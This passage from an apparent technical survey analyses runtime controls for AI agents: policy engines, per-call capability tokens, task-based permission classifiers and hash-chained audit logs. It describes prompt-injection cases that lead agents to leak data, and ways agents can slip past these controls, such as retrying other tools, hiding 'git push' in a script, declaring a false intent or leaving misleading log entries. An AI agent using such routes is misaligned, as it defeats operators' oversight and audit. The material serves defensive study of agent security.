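The symbol `:-` means "if", and the commas mean "and". PCAS denies action `a` if it sends something outside and depends on both an untrusted item and a confidential one. Two more rules define the dependency:

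```
DependsOn(a, x) :- Edge(x, a).
DependsOn(a, x) :- DependsOn(a, m), Edge(x, m).
```

The second of these refers to itself, so it also covers indirect dependencies, including ones that run through another agent. Datalog is practical here because the agent has to wait for the answer, and Datalog queries always finish in a reasonable time.

Palumbo and colleagues describe PCAS as a form of attribute-based access control in which the action's history is one of the attributes. Access control is therefore broader than Kaptein and colleagues' formula suggests.

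In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini read a file with a hidden instruction to email top-secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a prompt against leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With a rule like the one above, it never sent them, and it still completed a legitimate email task in all five trials.

The second experiment used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the first version of the paper, Palumbo and colleagues chose six tasks that tend to provoke violations, such as one in which a customer insists on cancelling a flight for a reason the airline doesn't accept. On the two cancellation tasks, agents passed 2 of 30 trials with the airline's policy in their prompts and all 30 with PCAS. The later version of the paper covers every airline and retail task and keeps the written policy in the prompt both with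 and without PCAS.

| Tasks | Trials per condition | Passed without enforcement | Passed with enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six selected tasks | 90 | 48% | 93% |
| All 50 airline tasks | 600 | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| All 114 retail tasks | 1,368 | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The full benchmark is a better guide to ordinary work than the rise from 48% to 93%, which comes from six tasks. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) repeats that rise without mentioning the number of tasks. In the full airline test, the whole gain came from task and model combinations in which the system had denied at least one action. Success on these rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, and on the rest it stayed at 84.8%.

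These figures measure task success, not compliance. The benchmark mainly compares the final database with the expected one, so an agent can act in a forbidden order and still get full marks. In 17 retail trials without enforcement, the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those trials got full marks. This supports Kaptein and colleagues' main point, since an overseer who looked only at the outcome would have missed the violations.

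### Writing the rules

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no action breaks the rules as written, provided every action passes through their system and the system records events correctly. The guarantee doesn't cover policy rules that were left out of the Datalog version. For example, both customer-service policies allow only one tool call at a time, but the researchers didn't encode this rule. About a third of the airline turns with tool calls contained more than one, with or without enforcement.

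A rule can also be wrong. The cancellation rule printed in the first version denied every request that cited an accidental booking. The later version permits these cancellations in some cases, such as within 24 hours of booking.

A rule that requires approval has to define what the approval covers. Kaptein and colleagues' example only requires an approval step somewhere on the path, so a person's approval of one email would also allow the next. The airline rules in the later PCAS paper have a similar gap, because a customer's "yes" counts anywhere in the relevant conversation and isn't tied to a particular reservation. The paper's retail rules do tie an earlier confirmation to a specific order.

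Another demonstration applies a more precise rule to a coding agent. The agent can publish code with `git push` only if a security scanner has passed every edit in a scan run after that edit. In one run, the agent wrote a search function that let attackers insert database commands. Its own tests passed, but the system denied the push. The agent then ran the scanner, fixed the fault, scanned again and published the code. A rule that only required a scan at some point before the push would have accepted one from before the edit.

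### AgentSpec: triggers, checks and responses

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a simpler language, in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before an agent transfers money, AgentSpec checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user. It can also stop the task, take a preset action or have the model reconsider.

A check can use the agent's whole path, but most of the printed examples check only the next action, such as whether a robot is about to pour water onto a laptop. The results therefore support blocking actions during a run more strongly than they support rules about sequences.

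On a benchmark of risky programming requests, the agent tried to run 422 programs and AgentSpec flagged 333 of them (79%). The paper's headline figure of over 90% matches these counts only without two categories whose programs turned out not to contain the fault in question. The researchers also reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 run because they judged them harmless.

In a test on household robot tasks, AgentSpec prevented every hazardous action, but the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took about 1 to 3 milliseconds.

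Wang, Poskitt and Sun also asked OpenAI's o1 model to write the rules. Its rules caught 87.3% of risky programs that it hadn't seen as examples. But some of the rules were too broad. When the researchers asked for a rule against harmful pouring, the model wrote one that banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

### Who sets the probabilities?

In Kaptein and colleagues' framework, the organisation that runs the agents sets the scores, usually by filling in templates. They acknowledge that Kyvvu's scores measure how serious a concern is, not how often a violation occurs. For instance, the 0.5 for the sales email came from dividing one sensitivity label by another, so it doesn't mean that half of such emails break the policy.

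To turn scores into real probabilities, an organisation needs many runs in which people have marked the violations. Kaptein and colleagues say not enough of this data exists yet, and they call this the central open problem. For now, they advise operators to test a new rule by logging its scores without acting on them.

The formula for combining policies can also mislead. If 20 policies each return 0.05, the combined score is

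1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

This is the probability of at least one violation only if the 20 risks are independent. If all the policies respond to the same sensitive file, the true probability could be close to 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues recognise that many low scores can together cause a block and recommend testing policies together.

They also want each organisation to set a budget for the expected number of violating tasks, calculated from the score at each task's last step. This can miss an earlier violation. For example, the sales email scores 0.5, but if the agent finishes by replying to the user, that last step scores 0 under the same rule. A budget based on the highest score in the run would at least count the email.

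Other proposals handle uncertainty more carefully but still depend on someone's estimates. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) starts with probabilities that someone has to supply for basic facts and calculates the rest through Datalog rules. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, recommends giving a range with each score. A risk of 0.4 with a range of 0.35 to 0.45 calls for a different response from one with a range of 0.15 to 0.85.

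PCAS avoids the problem by returning only yes or no, but some of its rules use a language model to decide which. In one demonstration, a manager's agent asked a personal agent when its user was free. A model-based check rejected the first reply because it mentioned medical appointments. The second reply gave only the times. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a cleverly worded reply could pass the check, and they don't know how often this would happen under attack.

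### Keeping shared state up to date

An engine that watches many agents can decide before it has the latest information. Kyvvu's shared state is eventually consistent, meaning its copies agree only after a delay. If the advisory agent reads a deal file and contacts the trading agent a moment later, the engine may check a copy that doesn't yet include the read. Kaptein and colleagues accept that their system can miss violations when many agents act at once. They suggest strict consistency for the most sensitive barriers, which would make agents wait longer.

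The later version of PCAS numbers every update to the graph. Each request includes the number of the update it depends on, and the system waits until its copy of the graph has caught up to that update. This solves the problem of delayed updates for recorded events, but a background task can still send messages that the recording code doesn't cover.

### Code that the agent writes

Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that their policies can't detect an action inside a script, such as the upload in `report.py`, unless the surrounding software breaks the script into smaller steps. An agent could also avoid the monitored email tool by writing its own function to send email. They recommend restricting code execution or running it in a sandbox that reports each system call as a step, though nobody has yet worked out how to connect such a sandbox to the policy engine.

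PCAS covers part of this gap by intercepting two common Python libraries for web requests, so a tool's code can't use them to get around the checks. The rule for the coding agent is easier to evade, because it detects a push by matching the text `git push` in the command. If the agent put `git push` in a script called `release.sh` and ran the script, the rule wouldn't detect the push.

AgentSpec inspects the text of a Python program before it runs. This can work well for obvious risks, but AgentSpec flagged only 3 of 25 programs in the side-channel category, where programs leak information indirectly, for example through timing.

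### When a blocked agent takes another route

Agents often try again after a denial. Under one policy in the merger-plans experiment, the system blocked eight attempts to email the outsider across five trials. Retrying can be useful because PCAS explains what is missing, so the agent can correct its request. In the full airline test, 52 of the 68 trials with a denial still succeeded. But the explanation could also help a manipulated agent find a way around the rule.

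Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can lead agents to act in ways nobody anticipated. Their engine scores each new proposal, so it can catch a workaround that one of its policies covers. But suppose the engine blocks the sales email, and the agent saves the summary in a shared folder instead. Later, a second agent emails the file to an outsider as part of a different task. The engine tracks the highest sensitivity separately for each task, so the second task starts at zero unless someone has labelled the new file. Labels that follow data from file to file, like those in AgentLoupe, could close this gap.

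The framework also assumes that agents don't deliberately plan around the engine. Kaptein and colleagues considered this assumption reasonable for the agents of March 2026, but fragile. As one remedy, they suggest simulating the agent's next few steps before allowing the current one. The simulation would probably need a model, which could make the policy's results less predictable. Even without a long-term plan, an agent may be able to get around a rule by trying a different tool after each refusal.

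An operator can remove some of these routes before the task begins. *Article 14 at runtime* describes an agent that can read, export and delete data, where each action is harmless alone but the sequence could be theft. One commenter replied that the first question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. If the task only requires reading, the operator can withhold the other two, and the agent can't complete the harmful sequence with the tools it has.

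## Can permissions follow the task instead of the tool?

Few operators could withhold unneeded permissions by hand for every request, so most agents keep the same broad permissions all the time. Several systems, building on an idea from the 1960s, now try to issue narrow permissions automatically, for one task or even one call.

### Capabilities and the confused deputy

According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966 in a design for an operating system that could run many programs at once. Each computation in the design has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it.

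*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. The usual alternative is an access control list, which names the users who may access an object. The paper also formulates the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges they need for the job.

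*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) makes the classic argument for capabilities by describing an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable code, had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

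The compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority, and things other than files also needed protection.

In a capability system, the company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the output file. Each capability both identifies the file and authorises the compiler to write to it. A user can't direct the compiler to the billing file without a capability for it. Some engineers regard capabilities and access control lists as two versions of the same thing, but Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that they are fundamentally different.

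### When the deputy is a language model

The sales agent is in a similar position to the compiler. It has authority to send email for the user, and the supplier's page gives it an address. But a capability for sending email wouldn't solve the problem by itself. The compiler's code determines which capability it uses for which file, whereas a model chooses based on everything in its input. Hidden text can therefore lead an agent to use a valid capability for an attacker.

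Classical systems also trust a program to hold its own capabilities and pass on narrower ones. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, argues that operators shouldn't trust a language model to do this, so another component has to decide which permissions the model gets.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, call such agents confused deputies "by construction". Their system hides risky tools until the task needs them and trusted evidence authorises their use. If *s* is the set of facts established so far, *R* the facts a tool requires and α the authorisations it requires, the model can see a risky tool only if

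*R* ⊆ *s* and α ⊆ *s*

An agent gets the tool for sending emails only when its task requires sending one and a trusted step has confirmed the recipient, so an agent that only has to summarise an email never gets it.

On a benchmark that Iyer and Babu built, this eliminated the injected calls to high-risk tools, and tests with seven models showed the same pattern. The protection failed when an injection could forge an authorisation, for example by marking a recipient as confirmed. It also doesn't check the arguments once a tool is visible, so the agent could still send an email to the wrong person.

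### AgentCap: a permission for each call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, do check arguments. Their system issues a signed token for each call, in five steps:

1. The model proposes a call and declares an intent from a fixed list, such as `pay_bill`.
2. A policy engine outside the model runs seven checks on the request.
3. If every check passes, the engine issues a signed token. Otherwise, it refuses and records the reason.
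4. The agent presents the token to a gateway. The gateway verifies the signature, expiry time and remaining number of calls, and confirms that nobody has revoked the token. It also compares the agent, action and resource with those in the token.
5. If everything matches, the gateway forwards the call to the tool.

The engine issues a token only if:

- AgentCap hasn't isolated the agent because of earlier suspicious behaviour.
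- The tool is in the operator's catalogue.
- Protected arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, have an acceptable source.
- The policy allows the declared intent for this tool.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent holds valid tokens for any steps that must come first.
- The new permission wouldn't complete a forbidden combination with others from the same session.

The last two checks resemble the rules on execution paths, but they apply to the permissions an agent has obtained instead of the actions it has taken.

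For the check on arguments, the operator marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's request, and others as untrusted, such as the text of a web page. AgentCap rejects a protected argument if its value comes only from untrusted sources. If an account number appears in both the user's request and an email, the agent can use it.

The trust score starts at 0.8 by default. A normal outcome moves it 1% of the way towards 1, and an anomalous one, such as a refusal, reduces it by 30%. Three anomalies in a row lower it to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses its permission to write after the second and all its permissions after the third.

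This could be harsh on an honest agent. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. Under the default settings, an agent whose first request is refused would then need 79 normal outcomes before it could send money. In their tests of 23 settings, every legitimate request went through, but each trial contained only one legitimate request.

An agent can pass a permission to a sub-agent in the same session. If *a* is the action, *r* the resource, *b* the budget of calls, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations allowed, the sub-agent's token (marked ′) must satisfy

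*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

The gateway checks every link in this chain back to the token that the policy engine issued. Because the resource can't change, an agent with permission to read a whole folder can't pass on permission for just one file in it. The condition also compares each sub-agent only with its parent, so by itself it would let an agent with a budget of five calls give two sub-agents five calls each.

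### The sales report under AgentCap

Suppose the operator in the sales-report example has written an AgentCap policy that permits all four tools for the intent `sales_report`. The recipient of an email is a protected argument. The user's contacts are a trusted source, and web pages are not. In the harmless version of the run, the token for `mail.send` could look like this:

```
token:          t-4471
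agent:          report-agent
session:        s-208
action:         send
resource:       outgoing-mail
intent:         sales_report
trust score:    0.81
issued:         09:14:48
expires:        09:15:18
budget:         1 call
prerequisites:  files.read
exclusions:     external_communication
audit record:   a-9150
```

The agent read the sales file 46 seconds before this token was issued. If the permission to read had also lasted only 30 seconds, it would have expired, and the engine would have refused the email because a prerequisite was missing.

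The policy would have the following results in the two versions of the run.

| Call | Harmless version | Version with the hidden instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `files.read` | Allowed | Allowed |
| `web.fetch` | Allowed | Allowed |
| `shell.run` | Allowed | Allowed, and the script uploads the customer list |
| `mail.send` | Allowed, because the address is in the user's contacts | Refused, because the address is only on the supplier's page |

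AgentCap stops the email but not the script's upload, which isn't a tool call.

The declared intent gives limited protection because the model chooses it. The user asked only for a summary and an email, so the operator might leave `web.fetch` out of the tools for `sales_report`. But if the policy allows web access for `supplier_research`, the model could declare that intent instead. The engine checks whether the policy permits the tool for the declared intent, not whether the intent matches the user's request. AgentCap's permissions therefore follow the operator's list of possible tasks more closely than they follow the actual task.

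### What AgentCap blocked, and at what cost

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two prompt-injection benchmarks. They used 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks from AgentDojo, and 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, for which they built 51 ordinary tasks themselves. The arrows show the change from no defence to AgentCap.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed during an attack | Change in tasks completed without an attack |
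| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | −5.9 points |

The losses in the last column amount to about 3, 7, 6 and 3 tasks, and each figure comes from a single run. These losses are too small to show whether AgentCap causes larger losses with one model than with the other. The reduction in successful attacks is much larger and occurs in all four tests.

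Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o only tried to change the text of the agent's answer, which AgentCap doesn't control. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or passed the attacker's value through a field that the policy hadn't marked as untrusted. An operator could close the last two gaps, but only after finding them.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks, then left them unchanged during the tests. The policies had no rules against particular attacks, but their writers knew what users would ask for, which an operator may not. With unexpected requests, AgentCap might refuse more legitimate work. The attacks also weren't designed around AgentCap's policies, so the zeros are weak evidence of how well it would stop an attacker who looks for an unprotected argument.

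A smaller test shows that a short lifetime and a limited call budget aren't enough. AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls in a scripted attack. A version that limited only the lifetime and number of calls admitted eight calls before its budget ran out.

### IntentCap: which source may decide what

AgentCap treats a source as either trusted or untrusted. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) argue that an agent also needs to know which parts of a task each source may influence. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and create an issue (a task entry) in a named code repository. The PDFs should influence the text of the issue but not the choice of repository.

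Their system, IntentCap, divides context sources into four kinds and gives each one control over different parts of a permission:

| Source | What it may supply |
| --- | --- |
| User's request | The goal, selected files, allowed destinations and approvals |
| Workflow instructions | The steps that the procedure allows |
| Tool definitions | The form of the call and the credentials it uses |
| Results and files | Values observed during the task |

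IntentCap calls its short-lived permissions leases. For the PDF task, it works as follows:

1. Software labels each input by where it entered the system, so a tool's reply always counts as a result, whatever it claims about itself.
2. Another component takes the user's maximum authority from structured fields in the request, here the two files and the repository.
3. A language model proposes a lease to create one issue in that repository. The lease includes a pointer to the part of the user's request that names the repository.
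4. A deterministic checker verifies the pointer and confirms that every part of the lease comes from the right source. The lease may narrow the user's authority but not widen it.
5. The agent creates the issue, and the lease expires.

If hidden text in a PDF persuades the model to propose the attacker's repository, the pointer has nothing to refer to in the user's request, so the checker rejects the proposal. The model can still make a poor choice, such as picking the wrong one of two repositories the user named, but it can't add a third.

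This strictness would cause problems in the sales run, where the user asked the agent to email "the team" but gave no address. An address from the contacts would count as a result, which can't supply a destination, so IntentCap would probably refuse even the harmless email. The user would have to select the mailing list or explicitly authorise the agent to look up the address.

IntentCap's design also covers the operating system, where it turns accepted leases into rules on files, programs and network connections. Such a rule could stop `report.py` from contacting the outside server.

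Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe ones. In a separate replay, it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions and passed 2,554 of 2,556 applicable checks. When they merged all four sources into one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94%). It therefore relies heavily on keeping the sources separate, which is unsurprising because most of its rules concern which source supplied what.

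These figures describe decisions about recorded events. Zheng and colleagues leave three questions for future work: how often attacks succeed against a complete agent, how long the checks take, and whether an attacker could fool the component that labels sources. The IntentCap results are therefore weaker evidence than the AgentCap results, even though IntentCap's rules follow the user's request more closely.

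### CaMeL: permissions attached to data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, attaches the restrictions to data instead of calls. One model writes a short program from the user's request. As the program runs, CaMeL labels each value with where it came from and who may receive it. Before a tool runs, CaMeL checks the labels on its arguments. Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities, although the labels restrict where a value can go rather than give their holder access to anything.

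In the sales run, a CaMeL program might look up the team in the contacts, read the sales file, summarise it and send the result. Text on the supplier's page couldn't add a step to this program. If the program took an address from the page, the address would carry a label, and a rule for `mail.send` could reject the address based on that label.

In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain that when the plan is written as code, security engineers can check whether it matches the user's goal by using existing methods for tracing instructions and data through a program. FIDES, a system from the same year, uses a similar design.

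Later systems have improved on CaMeL mainly by letting agents complete more ordinary work. In the test by Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues described earlier, their own system allowed far more harmless runs than CaMeL but blocked somewhat fewer attacks. AgentCap stopped every AgentDojo attack on GPT-5.4 and only modestly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. But Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao didn't run CaMeL on the same tasks, so it's too early to say that AgentCap has surpassed it.

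### Who decides what a task needs?

All these systems need someone to decide which permissions a task requires. Under AgentCap, the operator decides in advance, and mistakes are easy to make. In one customer-service policy, the rules for deleting a customer contradicted each other, so no agent could obtain that permission. AgentCap's program for checking policies before use found this error, but it can't detect whether the operator has marked the wrong source as trusted.

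A model can write the policy instead. Progent, an earlier system, has the agent's own model write rules for each task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, agents completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks under Progent, compared with 78.4% under AgentCap. Progent's rules often allowed only the argument values the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. AgentCap had an advantage in this comparison because people who had read the tasks wrote its policies.

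Noyan suggests a third method, in which a separate classifier reads the user's request before the agent starts and predicts which permissions the task needs. To test this, Noyan had a language model write 600 requests from employees in six departments of a fictional company. The model then labelled each request with the minimum permissions it required, from a list of 15 that included `database_read` and `email_send_external`.

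People don't always agree on this minimum. One expert independently labelled 60 of the requests, then reviewed 20 disagreements with the model. The expert attributed 10 to their own mistakes and 8 to the model's, and judged 2 ambiguous. Setting limits by department also proved difficult. In the first version of the dataset, 46 requests needed a permission that the employee's department didn't have, although the work was plausible. Noyan revised the policy and permissions and regenerated the requests, which reduced the number to three.

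A follow-up paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), compares three classifiers on 100 held-out requests. The first is a simple statistical method based on word counts. The second is Claude Haiku 4.5 with six examples in its prompt. The third is RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model that Noyan trained on the other 500 requests.

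| Classifier | Requests with at least one unnecessary permission | Requests missing at least one necessary permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word counts | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |

A missing permission can stop the work, and an unnecessary one gives an attacker more to use. Stricter settings grant fewer unnecessary permissions but leave out more necessary ones. Before the tests, Noyan set two conditions for practical use: fewer than 10% of requests should lack a necessary permission, and average precision (the share of granted permissions that were necessary) should be at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions.

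The RoBERTa-large classifier still removed far more permissions than department limits did. Compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions, and weighted by risk, department limits removed 27.9% of permissions, the classifier removed 84.2%, and the two together removed 84.4%. These percentages include necessary permissions that were removed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. With both limits in place, 23% of requests lacked at least one permission they needed.

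Finer permissions would help. `database_read` accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants, and it covers both a harmless table and a confidential one. Noyan also tried banning dangerous pairs of permissions from the start, without the classifier. This blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate requests in three departments. Of the 57 requests blocked, 56 didn't need both permissions. A rule on the execution path, which applies only when the agent tries to use the second permission, could have let those 56 through.

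These figures come from invented requests at one fictional company, labeled mostly by a language model. They measure how closely a classifier reproduces those labels, not how many attacks it would prevent. Real requests may be vaguer, and an attacker who can alter the request can get the classifier to grant more permissions.

### Open-ended tasks and agents that use a screen

Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that anyone can always determine the right permissions from a request. In their example, a user first asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing code. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue. The operator could clear the agent's context and work out new permissions, which is safe but loses everything the agent has learned. If the operator keeps the context, it may contain text from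 an attacker, who could then influence the new permissions.

While writing the summary, the agent may find that issue 745 depends on another issue and decide to read that too. A user would probably welcome this, but prompt injections also rely on the agent changing its plan because of something it read. Christodorescu and colleagues think the difference depends on where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the task.

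Noyan acknowledges a similar problem with investigating a software failure. The agent may start by reading a ticket, then need to read the code, and then need to run it. A classifier given only the original request must either leave out the later permissions or grant them all at the start. AgentCap and IntentCap avoid part of this problem by deciding on each call as it comes up. They still need a rule that covers the new step, and under IntentCap a new destination requires the user's authority.

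Limiting clicks and keystrokes does little to restrict an agent that operates a screen, because the same click can post a comment or delete a project. CaMeL's approach doesn't solve this, since it assumes tools with clear meanings. ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that use a web browser, instead applies rules to the requests that the browser sends to websites, where posting a comment and deleting a project look different. But website developers have to help describe what the requests mean, and researchers still need a reliable way to derive the rules from what the user asked for. The rules also don't cover actions that send no web request, which may include a desktop program changing a local file.

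Task-based permissions therefore work best for agents that have well-defined tools and do the same kinds of work repeatedly. For an open-ended investigation, an operator may have to grant fairly broad read access and require new approval before the agent changes or sends anything.

### What a permission decision should leave in the record

A permission system has to gather many of the facts that an ordinary tool-call log omits. The seven elements of a tool call that Surapani and colleagues list are also a useful checklist for recording a decision. The table applies them to the approved email in the harmless sales run and compares them with the fields that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao list.

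| Element | Value for the email | Where AgentCap records it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principals | The user, then the reporting agent | The token names only the agent |
| Operation | Send an email | Token |
| Target | Outgoing mail | Token |
| Arguments | Recipient, subject and text | No listed field |
| Scope of the delegation | One email within 30 seconds, for a sales report | Token |
| Time and session | 09:14:48, session s-208 | Token |
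| Provenance | The address came from the user's contacts | No listed field, though the stated reason could include it |

The engine already checks the recipient and its source before it issues the token, so recording both would take little extra work. Omitting the user is more serious, because the agent may work for many people. A delegation identifier in the record would link the decision to the person whose authority the agent used.

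AgentCap links its records well. The same part of the program makes the decision and writes the audit entry, and each token contains the entry's identifier, so an investigator can trace an approved call to the reason for its approval. The token doesn't show whether the agent used the permission, so the gateway also needs to record whether it forwarded the call and what the tool returned.

Logs need to record refusals in as much detail as approvals. When AgentCap refuses a call, it records the agent, the capability and the reason. In the version with the hidden instruction, an investigator would also want the recipient's address, which might help identify the attacker, and a link to the page it came from. IntentCap is designed to record the sources behind every refusal and approval.

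## Can the record be relied on after an incident?

A permission system can add useful facts to the log, such as the source of an address or the reason for a refusal. Before relying on these facts, an investigator needs to know whether anyone has altered the log, whether it is complete and whether its entries are true. A log can pass one of these tests and fail the others. In the sales-report example, someone could alter the log by deleting the row for `web.fetch` after the run. The upload by `report.py` never had a row, so the log was incomplete from the start. And if the script printed "summary written" without writing a summary, the log would contain a false entry even if nobody had altered it.

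### How a hash chain reveals changes

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value. The same data always gives the same value, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value.

In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. For three calls from the sales run, the hashes would be

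*h*₁ = *H*(`files.read`, 09:14:02, 0)

*h*₂ = *H*(`web.fetch`, 09:14:09, *h*₁)

*h*₃ = *H*(`mail.send`, 09:14:48, *h*₂)

where *H* is the hash function and the 0 shows that the first entry has no predecessor. Suppose someone later changes the web address in the second entry. The entry now has a different hash, but the third entry still contains the old *h*₂, so a check of the chain fails. If someone deletes the second entry, the third directly follows the first but doesn't contain *h*₁, and the check fails again.

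No later entry contains *h*₃, so someone could change the last entry without breaking any link. They could also change the second entry and recalculate *h*₂ and *h*₃ to produce a different but consistent log. The operator can guard against both by keeping a copy of *h*₃ where the forger can't reach it. This copy protects all three entries, since *h*₃ depends on *h*₂, which depends on *h*₁.

### Agent Flight Recorder

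*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies this method to AI agents. Its system records eight kinds of information about each action.

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that checked the proposal, their verdicts and the policy version |
| Human approval | Who approved the action, when, and what the approval request displayed |
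| Execution | The exact command or request that went to the tool |
| Effects | The return value, change of state, outside response or error |
| Context provenance | Retrieved documents, earlier tool results and the environment, such as testing or production |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software, tools and add-ons |
| Delegation provenance | The agent that requested the work, the matching event in its log and the scope of the authority it passed on |

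These fields cover most of what an ordinary tool-call log omits, though another component still has to establish the facts that go into them. The list has no separate field for the user who set the task. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models, it can expose private or proprietary information, and a supplier's contract may prohibit logging it.

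The recorder protects the events in five steps:

1. It writes each event in a format that always produces the same bytes for the same content. It can also encrypt the content and store it separately, leaving only a hash and basic details in the log.
2. It adds the hash of the previous entry.
3. After every 100 events, it combines their hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one value remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final value is its root.
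4. It combines the root *M*ₜ with the value from the previous batch: *R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁), where ‖ means joining the two.
5. It publishes *R*ₜ, which is 32 bytes long, on a public blockchain.

The operator can prove that one event belongs to a batch of 100 by supplying only about seven other hashes. An auditor can then recalculate the root and compare it with the published value. If the auditor is investigating three events out of a thousand, the operator can hand over the keys to just those three.

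Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain only for parties who haven't agreed in advance on a trusted intermediary. For an internal audit, they consider it enough to keep a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite. They compare the blockchain with other ways of publishing the hash values, such as a timestamping service, but didn't test the alternatives.

They did test what each layer detects by tampering with ten positions in a log of 10,000 synthetic events.

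| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With published values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second, consistent history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% figure comes from one miss in ten, which occurred at the last event in the log. The bottom row covers a forger who also recalculates the later hashes, which can be detected only by using a value stored elsewhere. The techniques are standard, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

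The overhead is small. The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and stored 512 bytes instead of 272. (The paper's abstract presents the totals, 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, as the overhead.) Publishing the values for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated these prices from assumed fees and measurements on a test network.

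The batch size also determines how much an attacker can rewrite after taking over the machine, because events since the last publication have no outside protection. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of events exposed. A batch of 10 reduces this to 10 seconds but costs ten times as much to publish. The published value can't restore lost content, so if the operator loses the stored log and has no copy, an auditor can establish only that a log existed.

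The recorder made some searches far more precise. In a synthetic attack, a text search for checks by a safety rule returned 79 events, only one of them relevant, while a search on the policy field returned just that one. This benefit comes from the named fields and would be the same without hashes. The researchers wrote the scenario and the searches, so real investigators might see a smaller difference.

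### Missing actions and false entries

A hash chain protects only the events added to it, so it would remain valid despite the missing upload by `report.py`. An operator could also drop an event before the recorder adds it to the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals.

One partial remedy, proposed for future work, is to run the gateway on special hardware that issues a signed statement of which code is running. An outsider could then check that nobody had switched off the recording. This would make the gateway harder for agents to bypass, but a leaked signing key or a route around the protected hardware would still defeat the check. Investigators can also compare records from two different places. If an operating-system recorder captured an upload that is missing from the gateway's log, the log has a gap.

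The chain preserves false entries as well as true ones, so an investigator also has to check where each fact came from. A gateway can take the time from its own clock, the credential from the connection and the arguments from the request it forwards. An agent can't falsify the arguments without changing the action it is trying to take, but it can give the wrong purpose or source for a call and the call will still work. The rest of the log may not contradict that label, so a mistaken or manipulated agent can leave a misleading account.

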